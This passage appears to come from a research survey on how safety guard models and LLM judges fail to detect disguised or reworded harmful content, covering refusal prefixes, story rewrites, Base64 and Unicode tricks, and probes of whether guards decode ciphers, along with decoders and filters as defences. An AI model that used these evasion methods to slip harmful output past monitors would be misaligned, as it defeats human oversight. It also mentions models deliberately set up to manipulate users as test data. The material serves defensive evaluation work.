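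Models still produced near-copies of memorised passages, with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and", although nobody had asked them to disguise the text. When the filter removes the most likely token, the model uses the next most likely one, which is often a trivial variant, and then continues the memorised passage. So a filter placed inside the generation process can cause obfuscated outputs even without an attacker. A filter that only checks finished answers doesn't have this effect unless the system keeps generating new answers until one passes.

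The share of copied text that an exact-match filter is found to miss depends on what counts as a near-copy. Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as memorised if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorised outputs this way as with exact matching, so an exact-match filter would have missed half of them. They chose the cutoff by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many outputs or too few.

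### A detector with perfect recall by construction

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained language models to know secret codes, which are easier to define than near-copies. They then trained the models to refuse to reveal the codes, and tried to extract the codes anyway. Most of the paper is about what an unsuccessful search for leaks can prove, but one appendix compares detectors on 26,854 stored answers.

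Some answers contained the code with separators between the characters or in Base64. To label the answers, a program removed separators, tried one round of Base64 decoding, and then looked for the code. It labeled 6,426 answers, or 24%, as leaking the code.

One of the detectors had no copy of the code and checked only for its format. After the same cleaning and decoding, it flagged any answer with 16 characters in a row from the set used in the codes (capital letters except I and O, and the digits 2 to 9). Every leaked code has that format, so the detector was guaranteed to flag every answer that the labelling program had marked as a leak, which gave it a recall of 1.

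It flagged 11,400 answers, of which 4,974 contained a string of the right shape but the wrong value. Precision was therefore 56.37%, ranging from 45% to 82% across the ten model set-ups. In all, 20,428 answers didn't leak the code, so the false-positive rate was about 24%. Ordinary conversations contain far fewer strings of this shape, so neither precision nor the false-positive rate would carry over to normal traffic.

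The perfect recall also doesn't show what the detector's decoder misses, because the labelling program used the same decoding steps. Both programs could undo only separators and one round of Base64. If a model had spelled out the code in words or put it through another cipher, both would have missed it, and recall would still have been one.

Feng and Stiller also applied Llama Guard 3 8B to the stored answers and counted its general verdict of "unsafe" as a detected leak. This is a weak test of whether the guard can read an encoded answer, because revealing a made-up code in a polite sentence may not break any rule the guard was trained on. The guard could read the answer and still label it safe.

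The comparison also lacks matched plain copies, so it doesn't measure a detector gap. A program can check for a code because it has one correct value, but instructions for making a weapon can take any number of forms. Neither study measured how much recall falls when a model writes harmful answers in leetspeak, look-alike letters or a cipher, so the loss could be small or very large.

### A refusal in front of a harmful answer

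A harmful answer can be in plain English and still contain wording that a detector associates with safe text. Feng and colleagues (a different Feng from the previous study), who found the link between wording and labels in two sets of guard training data, tested this with refusals. In the first set, WildGuardMix, 10,651 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". In the second, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard model trained on either set could learn to treat refusals as safe.

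They took harmful answers from existing test sets and inserted one sentence of refusal into each. An answer that refuses and then gives the harmful instructions is still harmful, so the correct label doesn't change. They tried three refusals on each answer and counted the answer as lost if the guard flagged the original but passed at least one of the altered versions. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that aren't refusals, such as a fact about Paris.

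These are the results for 282 harmful answers from the WildGuard test set, with the sentence at the start:

| Guard model | Flagged, unaltered | Lost to any of three refusals | Lost to any of three control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67% | 38% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 76% | 16% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64% | 18% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62% | 6% | 4% |
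| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 77% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81% | 6% | 4% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71% | 6% | 5% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 65% | 5% | 4% |

All the percentages are shares of the 282 answers. Putting a refusal in front of the harmful answers cut WildGuard's detection rate from 67% to 29%, so it missed more than half of those it had caught before. The control sentences had almost no effect on the rate, which is strong evidence that WildGuard responds to the refusal and not just to any added text.

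The loss also grew as the refusal became more complete. WildGuard lost 7% of the answers with an apology alone and 38% with a full apologetic refusal. It lost none with a fragment that contained some of the same words but no refusal. A detector that only checked for suspicious and reassuring words would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

These losses differ slightly from a detector gap because Feng and colleagues don't subtract the answers that a guard caught only after the change. They also gave the attacker three tries, although for WildGuard one refusal caused the entire loss.

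The guards trained on the two sets with lopsided labels, WildGuard and the two GuardReasoner models, account for three of the four worst results. The two Nemotron models were trained on Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by offering other help. These models lost hardly more to refusals than to the control sentences. This fits the training data being the cause of the problem, but the guards also differ in other ways. Retraining one guard on each kind of data separately would be a more direct test.

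For the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, adding a refusal to the start of harmful answers lowered the share flagged by only about two points more than adding a control sentence, or around six answers out of 282. This test therefore gives little reason to think that refusals in particular make those two detectors miss harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 8B did worse when the refusal came at the end. It flagged 51% of 394 unaltered harmful answers from the Aegis2 test set, and that share fell by 24 points when a refusal was added. But the control sentences were added only at the start, so some of that drop may come from adding any sentence to the end.

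Five of the guards also classify whether an answer is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict to "unharmful", its refusal verdict also changed to "refusal" 62% of the time. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was 19%. In the other cases, the guards labeled the answer harmless without labeling it a refusal, so misclassifying the answer as a refusal can explain only some of the changed harm verdicts.

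Nobody knows how often this happens in real traffic, because the researchers inserted the sentences themselves. In one of the training sets, only 114 of the 20,605 harmful responses to harmful prompts (about 0.6%) are also refusals, which hints that it may be rare. Such responses would be more common if an attacker could influence how the model begins or ends its reply.

### The same answer in another style

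Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran something close to a full matched test on outputs. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers that people had already labelled, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels. They agreed with the originals in at least 99% of cases for every style, so the rewriting had preserved the harm. Four detectors classified all the versions:

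| Detector | Harmful missed, original | Missed as list | Missed as news | Missed as story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged as story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Lists made almost no difference. Stories produced gaps of 24 points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard, even though nobody had tried to fool the detectors. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 harmful answers, so WildGuard's 10-point gap is a net change of five answers. Even if none of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts changed in the other direction, the 95% interval for its 24-point gap would run from about 12 to 36 points.

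The three detectors that missed more harmful stories also flagged fewer harmless ones, as they would if an operator had raised their thresholds. The difference between the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the HarmBench classifier flagged fell from 66 points to 50, so it got worse at telling them apart, but by less than the 24-point gap suggests. WildGuard's difference fell from 86 points to 82, and most of its gap came from labelling more answers of both kinds "safe".

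Llama Guard 3 8B missed no more harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories than in their original form. On prompts, Bassani and Sanchez found a 31-point gap for the same model between plain requests and euphemistic ones. These results don't cleanly compare prompts with outputs, because a euphemism removes the words that signal harm, while a story may keep them. They do show that applying the gap on prompts to answers would be misleading.

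Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text around the harmful answers as a deliberate attack. This impaired detection far more than a change of style did, and in the worst cases WildGuard missed all 50 harmful answers.

### Judges that compare two answers

Developers often use a language-model judge to decide which of two answers is safer, for example when comparing two models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose models in this role on 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 safety-related prompts. In one test, they showed each judge an answer next to a copy with an apology added in front. The apology doesn't make the content safer, so the right verdict is a tie.

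GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the copy with the apology. Its net preference was 97%, on a scale where 0% means no preference and 100% means it chose that copy every time. The net preference was 83% for GPT-4o, 66% for Llama 3 70B and close to zero for Command R Plus. The smaller Command R had a net preference of 49% for the copy without the apology.

Effects were smaller when the two answers came from different models, which is the usual situation. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers had a larger effect on some judges, changing results by up to 29 points. Making answers longer without changing their meaning had a much smaller effect than adding an apology, changing results by at most two points.

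None of these figures is a miss rate. A judge that prefers the more apologetic of two harmful answers might still flag both if it assessed them separately. But the result suggests that the weakness Feng and colleagues found in guard models isn't limited to models trained on lopsided safety data.

Using several judges helps only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of three models, chosen partly because two of them had opposite biases toward answer order. The vote was much less sensitive to apologies and answer order than most individual judges, but both still affected it. Some judges were also inconsistent when given the same pairs of answers again. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, even at its least random setting.

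The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may handle apologies better. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) still found a different kind of rigidity in 13 general-purpose and specialised judges, which rarely changed a verdict when the context or the operator's definition of safety conflicted with what they had already learned. An operator therefore can't assume that instructing a judge to ignore stock apologies will work.

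### Harm without any telltale wording

Some harmful answers have no plain form to compare them with, because the harm lies in how the answer steers the user. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) calls these hidden intentions and describes ten kinds, including recommending a sponsor's product without disclosing the sponsorship and inventing a consensus ("most people think...") to discourage disagreement. Some of the ten, such as vagueness and excessive caution, would fall outside most operators' policies on harmful content.

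The test answers came from two small language models that were set up to show each behaviour when a certain topic came up and to answer normally otherwise, so the label for each answer was known. There were 400 prompts for each kind of behaviour, 4,000 in all, with half about one topic and half about another. People checked a sample of the labels. The behaviour was deliberately obvious, so real cases should be harder to detect.

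Classifiers trained on one topic often failed on the other, with F1 below 0.15 for several of the ten behaviours. They also flagged many harmless answers that shared vocabulary or style with the manipulative ones. The classifiers had relied on the topic rather than the behaviour, which is the same kind of failure as a guard that has learned particular words. These results don't measure a detector gap, however, because the test answers were different answers, not altered copies of the training answers.

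Language-model judges can take account of context, but Srivastav and colleagues report that these judges also became unreliable when they weren't told in advance what kind of manipulation to look for, and that using larger models or reasoning models didn't solve the problem.

False positives are a bigger problem when manipulative answers are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 answers are manipulative, and a judge catches nine of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. It would also flag about 500 harmless answers, so a human reviewer would read, on average, more than 50 flagged answers for each manipulative one they found.

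## Does a miss mean that the detector could not read the content?

A guard model can miss an obfuscated request in two ways, which look the same to the operator. It may fail to recover the harmful content from the altered text, or it may recover the content and still answer "safe".

The right fix for a miss depends on its cause. If the guard can't read Base64, it needs software that decodes the text first, or training that teaches it to read Base64. A guard that reads the text but passes it anyway needs a better rule for deciding whether what it has read is harmful.

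Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked inside two guard models that screen prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard 7B, to try to tell whether a miss was a failure to read the content or a failure to act on it. They call the first a capability failure and the second a policy failure.

### A probe trained on plain text

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on one such list. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

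score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is a constant. If the score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the activations contain some information that differs between the two.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts from a public set called JailbreakBench and 100 harmless prompts on matching topics. They applied 19 reversible transforms to all 200: 12 ciphers and encodings, two that reverse the order of words or characters, and five that add or substitute Unicode characters. They added a short sentence naming the encoding before each encoded prompt.

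They trained the probe on the plain prompts and applied it unchanged to the encoded ones, so it should succeed only if something it learned from the plain text reappears when the guard processes the encoded version. A probe trained on encoded prompts could succeed by finding any difference between the two sets of strings, even if the guard had decoded nothing.

They tried the probe at all 32 layers and at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole input. The positions come from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied chat models. It found that activations at the end of the request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the input, after some formatting tokens, mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. Without those formatting tokens, Llama 3 8B refused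 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%. Recognising harm and refusing seem to be partly separate, at least in chat models, so a guard could plausibly recognise harm and still pass the request.

Zhang and colleagues determined the guard's verdict by comparing the scores it gave to the tokens for "safe" and "unsafe". Reading the scores one position too early is an easy mistake, and it gave a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

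Combining the probe's result with the verdict gives four possible outcomes for each harmful prompt:

| | Guard blocks | Guard passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the content | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked (failure to act) |
| Probe doesn't find it | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded (failure to read) |

A fifth value, "unmeasured", applies to any encoding on which the probe fails the controls described below. An unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that the guard failed to read the text, because the guard may represent the content in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or at a position nobody checked.

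### Most of the apparent reading was false

The usual way to check a probe is a permutation test. A program shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the encoded prompts 200 times, each time recording the best score the probe achieves anywhere in the guard. The probe passes if it scores better with the real labels than with nearly all of the shuffled ones.

The score here is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

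The probe passed this test on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. Taken at face value, both guards could read most of the ciphers and let nearly everything through. Each further control removed some of the encodings:

| Controls applied, cumulatively | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Matching for length | 6 | 7 |
| Control floor | 4 | 4 |
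| Held-out items | 3 | 4 |
| Wrapper check | 3 | 3 |

Length accounted for most of the false passes. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and all the encodings preserve that difference. Sorting the prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.65. The corrected test shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, so a probe that uses only length no longer scores better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

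The control floor deals with probes that pass the test but score barely higher than they would on unreadable text. Zhang and colleagues asked the general-purpose models underlying the guards to decode each prompt into plain English. Llama 3.1 8B failed every time on 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral 7B on 14. There is presumably nothing for the probe to find in those encodings, so the floor is its mean score on them plus two standard deviations. This method borrows from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which tests probes on tasks they can solve only by memorising.

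The floor removed the most striking result in the study. Llama Guard had apparently read 77 of 100 harmful prompts and blocked none when they were encoded with one Caesar shift, a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the guard probably couldn't either. Zhang and colleagues warn that a false positive in this kind of study looks like many apparent reads with no blocks, which is also how an exciting finding would look.

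A probe may memorise that a particular plain prompt is harmful and then recognise the same prompt in encoded form. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probe on half of the plain prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

Llama Guard's result on full-width letters (the wide forms used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters) then fell to 0.706, just below the floor of 0.707. The score ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across splits, so there was no good case for keeping the result.

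### Controls on the verdicts

The controls so far apply to the probe. The block rates need separate controls because encoding a prompt in this study changed both its characters and the sentence in front of it, which named the encoding. A guard might block the prompt because of that sentence, called the wrapper, without reading the rest.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran plain prompts inside each wrapper. This check removed one result, for WildGuard on combining marks (accents and similar signs added to letters). WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts in that form, but it blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts in the same wrapper. The removed result had been the largest remaining case in which a guard appeared to read the content and pass it, at 56 of 100 prompts.

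The wrapper did not cause the 44 false positives, since WildGuard also blocked 45 of the harmless prompts without it. WildGuard has a high false-positive rate on this set. The study's figures also imply that it blocked only about 5 of 100 harmless prompts written with combining marks, so it could still distinguish harmful from harmless to some extent. Dropping that result was cautious, but little was lost, because the probe had cleared its floor there by only 0.004.

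Length can distort block rates too. A guard that blocked the longest prompts would catch more harmful ones than harmless ones without understanding any of them. For each result, the researchers calculated the largest difference in block rates that such a rule could produce with the same number of blocks. On text with zero-width characters, this limit was 22 percentage points, well below the actual differences of 54 points for Llama Guard and 48 for WildGuard. The closest case was WildGuard on reversed word order, with an actual difference of 44 points and a limit of 34. If the researchers had measured length in characters instead of tokens, that limit would have been 22, and the margin would have appeared to be 22 points instead of 10.

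### What survived

Here are the block rates for the harmful prompts, together with the number that each guard apparently read but passed:

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3, blocked | WildGuard, blocked | Llama Guard 3, read but passed | WildGuard, read but passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no wrapper | 98 | 99 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 | 3 (0–8) | 4 (0–10) |
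| Zero-width characters | 83 | 71 | 8 (2–16) | 7 (2–14) |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 | 5 (0–14) | 3 (0–8) |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Combining marks | 79 | 25 | Unmeasured | Removed by the wrapper check |
| Invisible tag characters | 0 | 0 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Characters in reverse order | 0 | 0 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| 12 ciphers and encodings | 0, except 2 for ROT13 | 0 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

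All figures are per 100 harmful prompts. The plain rates follow from the false-positive rates and differences the paper reports. The ranges in brackets cover the middle 95% of the random splits and aren't confidence intervals.

The detector gap for zero-width text is therefore 15 points for Llama Guard and 28 for WildGuard, and for the ciphers it is nearly 100 points for both. On full-width letters, one guard blocked 85 prompts and the other blocked none, although both block almost everything in plain text. Bassani and Sanchez found that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 26% of their harmful prompts in ROT13, compared with 2% here. Their study used different prompts and no matching wrapper, so the two results don't contradict each other.

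Zhang and colleagues single out zero-width text because it is the only case where the range for the number of prompts read but passed excludes zero, which it does for both guards. Without the held-out items, the counts would have been 17 instead of 8 for Llama Guard and 23 instead of 7 for WildGuard.

But the right baseline may be 25% rather than zero, because the probe counts a prompt as read if it scores above 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, and a quarter of the harmless prompts do. Llama Guard missed 17 harmful prompts with zero-width characters, and the probe counted 8 of them as read, or nearly half. WildGuard missed 29, and the probe counted 7, or about a quarter. By this measure, the harmful prompts that WildGuard missed scored no higher on the probe than harmless prompts did. This is modest evidence that Llama Guard sometimes reads harmful content and passes it,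 and very little evidence that WildGuard does.

The researchers also looked for guards that block text merely because it looks encoded, as some Granite Guardian models seem to do with leetspeak. On the encodings that passed the controls, they found that at most 1 prompt in 100 was blocked for this reason. This is weak evidence, because they used a setting at which half of all harmless prompts count as read, and they didn't hold out items. With a stricter setting and held-out items, the figure was between 7 and 26 in 100.

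These results come from 100 harmful English prompts and one version of each guard. They don't cover detectors of model outputs. The method also requires access to a guard's activations, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial filters.

### Failure to read is real, at least in chat models

The probe can't show that the guards failed to read the ciphers, but other evidence suggests that models often can't read them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain text to a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed text in five ciphers. The AUROC was about 0.60, no better than length alone achieved on JailbreakBench. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to use the ciphers, the same probe reached up to 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text. Nobody had retrained the probe, so the improvement must have come from the model.

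This result complicates Zhang and colleagues' argument that more training on verdicts can't fix a failure to read. They reason that a detector can't apply a better rule to content it can't read. That seems right for training on plain text. But fine-tuning clearly can teach a model to decode, and training on labelled examples in a cipher might also teach it some decoding.

### Finding content is not the same as using it

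A probe can find information that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method, because the probe and the model are trained separately and a good probe score shows only a correlation. To show that a guard's verdict depends on a particular signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues describe this as their next experiment.

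A "harm" probe may respond to harmful-sounding wording rather than to harm itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that such probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A guard might recognise one alarming word between the zero-width characters without working out what the user wants. JailbreakBench's topic-matched harmless prompts reduce this risk but don't remove it.

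Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, did run an intervention, on rewording instead of encodings. He had 647 harmful requests written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. He then averaged the difference in the guard's activations between indirect and blunt versions, and added it while the guard processed other indirect requests. The text stayed the same:

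| Change to the activations | Flagged after half a step | Flagged after a full step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| Random direction | 28% | 26% |
| From indirect to blunt | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the measured harm signal removed | 57% | 85% |
| From indirect to blunt, computed from harmless requests | 70% | 96% |

A full step is the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions. The last row is the most informative. Its step comes from harmless requests, so it contains bluntness without harm, yet it made the guard flag nearly everything. The verdict evidently depends heavily on how bluntly a request is worded.

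This result doesn't fit neatly into either kind of failure. The guard's internal harm signal was weaker for indirect wording but still present. Used alone as a detector, that signal caught fewer indirect requests than the guard's verdict did, so there was no sign that the guard had clearly identified the harm internally but failed to flag it. Karne cautions that this was one guard and one intervention, and that other harm signals may remain elsewhere in the activations.

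AI agents, which act by calling software tools, provide a clearer case of unused information. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared pairs of agent records with identical messages and actions. The records differed only in the tool's description, where one record omitted some information and the omission made the action unsafe. Three guards gave the unsafe record the higher score no more often than chance, but a direction in their activations ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time. The direction no longer separated the pairs when Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never used, so it wasn't just detecting missing text. However, they had derived the direction from similar pairs, so the guards may represent the difference without treating it as a danger.

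When a guard writes out its reasoning, readers can see if it fails to act on that reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes guards whose final decisions don't match their reasoning, and trains them to make the two agree.

Even when a model contains information it doesn't use, getting it to use that information may still be hard. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a general-purpose model separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The paper calls this a 53-point gap, but AUROC and recall measure different things, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The contrast is still large, and the techniques the researchers tried for correcting the answers by intervening inside the model didn't work.

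An operator may not need to know which failure occurred if the encoding is reversible. Both guards blocked at least 98 of the 100 harmful prompts in plain text, so decoding prompts before the guard checks them should prevent most of the misses either way. The cause matters more for paraphrase, because no program can undo it.

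## How far can the gap be closed, and at what cost?

Software can undo some transforms with almost no extra computation, which can close most of the gap for those transforms. Paraphrase is harder because it leaves nothing to decode. The remedies that might help need more training data, a larger model, or access to the internals of the model that writes the answers.

### Decoding before the detector reads

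Unicode's NFKC normalization replaces variant forms of a character with the ordinary one, so full-width and mathematical bold letters become plain letters. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, WildGuard blocked 99 of 100 harmful prompts in plain letters and none in full-width letters, so NFKC should recover nearly all of those misses. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "а", which belongs to another alphabet, or delete zero-width spaces. It also damages some harmless text, for example by turning "5²" into "52".

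A detector needs a decoder to handle ciphers, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, put one in front of Llama Guard 3 8B. The system first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, and if it is, the system translates it with Google's translation service. Otherwise, the system tries different alphabet shifts, to undo a Caesar cipher, until the language detector recognises English. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard on 940 jailbreak prompts.

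They tested the system on 1,879 harmful prompts, each rewritten with ten jailbreak techniques. Three of the ten disguise the text:

| Form of the prompt | Caught by Llama Guard 3 alone | Caught with decoder and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Decoding can't explain all of this. A perfectly decoded prompt is just a plain prompt, and Llama Guard alone caught 81.6% of those.

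When each component was tested separately, average recall over the ten techniques rose from 57.7% to 76.2% with the decoder and no fine-tuning. If the decoder changed verdicts only on the three disguises, recall on those must have risen from about 13% to about 75%, and the average gap between plain and disguised prompts would have fallen from 68 points to about 6.

Fine-tuning alone raised average recall to 92.3%, and adding the decoder raised it to 94.1%. The decoder may have added so little because the guard had already trained on examples of all ten techniques in the test. The decoder had a similar advantage, since it handles exactly the three disguises that the test contains. Neither result shows what would happen with a cipher that the developers hadn't planned for.

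Yang and colleagues use a single score, the geometric mean of recall and the share of safe prompts that the guard passes. Calculated back from that score, false alarms stayed at about 0.1% of 2,000 safe prompts with the decoder but rose to about 1% with fine-tuning, possibly because all the fine-tuning examples were labelled "unsafe". The safe prompts were ordinary English instructions, so the test didn't measure how the system treats a harmless Base64 string or a harmless question in Zulu.

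The decoder added 38 milliseconds (11%) to a median response time of 333 milliseconds. Nearly all of the added time came from the Caesar cipher step, which may run the language detector on 25 different shifts. The Zulu step added a median of only half a millisecond across all prompts, but fewer than one in ten prompts was in Zulu, so the median doesn't reflect how long a real call to a translation service takes.

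The published algorithm decodes a Base64 prompt and sends the result straight to the guard. If that result is in a Caesar cipher, the guard receives text that is still enciphered. A more thorough program would repeat the decoding until no decoder finds anything more. It would need a limit on the number of rounds, or somebody could slow the service down with text encoded many times.

A decoder can also turn readable text into junk by decoding it wrongly. Running the guard on both the original and the decoded version avoids losing the original but requires a second run whenever a decoder produces something. It also adds a second chance of a false alarm, so a guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts could flag up to 2%, though probably fewer, since the two versions have the same content.

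### Flagging text that looks odd

A decoder has to know which transforms to try. A cheaper approach is to flag any text that doesn't resemble ordinary writing. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, do this with the tokeniser, which a language model has to run anyway:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

Encoded text breaks into more and shorter tokens than plain text. In one example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags any text whose average number of characters per token falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokeniser.

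The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five encodings: binary, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.4% for reversed text and 99.6% for each of the other four. The identical accuracy across those four suggests that the filter caught nearly every encoded prompt and that the remaining 0.4% of errors were plain prompts flagged by mistake. Since each comparison used equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, the false-positive rate would be about 0.8%.

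That is impressive for a filter that needs almost no computation, but a service that blocked every flagged prompt would wrongly block 8,000 of every million ordinary ones. Zychlinski and Kainan also chose the threshold on the same prompts they used for the test, though with one number to choose and so many prompts, this can't have improved the result much. A bigger worry is that other traffic may contain more program code, web addresses and serial numbers, which could cause more false alarms.

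The filter detects whether a prompt is encoded, not whether it is harmful. The encoded prompts in the test were ordinary ones from general collections, including a set about the video game Dota 2, so the accuracy figures measure how well the filter recognises encoding. It would flag a harmless recipe in Base64 as readily as instructions for a weapon, and it would miss a harmful request worded in euphemisms.

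The filter can also mistake ordinary Chinese and Arabic for encoded English, because text in those scripts has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokeniser to recognise such scripts and prevent this error. They didn't test disguised Chinese or Arabic, so it's not known whether the filter catches the sound-alike characters that Chinese users swap in.

One proposal for detecting partly encoded prompts is to check a sliding window of five tokens. The proposal includes an example but no false-positive rate. A 500-token prompt contains 496 such windows, and a single product code could cause a false positive by pushing one of them below the threshold.

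An older filter of this kind uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Yang and colleagues found that the filter caught 29% of their jailbreak prompts. They had set the threshold to flag around 1% of safe prompts, but their combined score implies that the filter flagged about 27% of them.

An operator can use these filters to choose which text to check further, instead of blocking everything they flag. A low number of characters per token is a good reason to try decoding the text or to send it to a detector that uses more computing power. A false alarm then wastes some computing time but doesn't annoy a user.

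### Training on disguised examples

Developers can also add disguised text to a guard's training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes a small guard for Russian and English, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers applied eight transforms to both harmful and harmless examples, so that odd spelling wouldn't by itself predict the label. Training took about five and a half hours on one data-centre graphics card, and the guard takes a median of 14 milliseconds to classify an input.

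One of the eight transforms imitates someone typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so each Russian letter comes out as the character on the same key. An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this form, and the released version misses 12.5%. The early version failed because the training cipher and the test cipher treated a handful of letters differently. The developers aligned the two ciphers and then changed the mix of disguised examples. They say this was not a controlled ablation, which would change one component at a time, because the two versions differ in other ways too.

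The transform is not held out, because the released guard trained on 3,548 examples of it and even the early version had trained on a near copy. The 12.5% therefore measures how well the guard learned this cipher. In an earlier series of models, a version trained without keyboard examples missed 62.6% of such requests, while one trained with them missed 35.7%, so the guard didn't learn the mapping without examples of it.

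Some of the improvement may also have come from flagging more of everything. The version just before the release missed 6.1% of the harmful requests but flagged 35.8% of the harmless ones. Changing the mix of examples lowered the false-positive rate to 26.2% but raised the miss rate to 12.5%. The report gives no false-positive rate for the version that missed 67.5%, so outsiders can't tell how much better the guard became at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

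Here are the released guard's errors on requests:

| Form of the request | In the training data? | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
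| Informal rewrite | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The transforms raised false alarms from 5.3% to an average of 13.9%, and misses from 4.1% to 12.3%. The starting figures come from the plain row, which covers the same requests before the developers transformed them. Its 5.3% is therefore a fairer baseline than the guard's 1.6% false-alarm rate on all clean requests, most of which have no altered copies.

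The guard handled text in all capitals fairly well without having been trained on it, apart from the false alarms. The informal rewrite is the only demanding transform that wasn't in the guard's training, and its gap of 27 points is by far the largest. It is also the closest of these transforms to a paraphrase.

The developers tried six more rounds of added data and one change of training objective, and found that reducing either false alarms or misses on disguised text repeatedly increased the other. One round cut false alarms on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout from 26.2% to 22.2%, but misses on a set of disguised harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, so they didn't release it. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments can't rule out that a larger guard could reduce both kinds of error.

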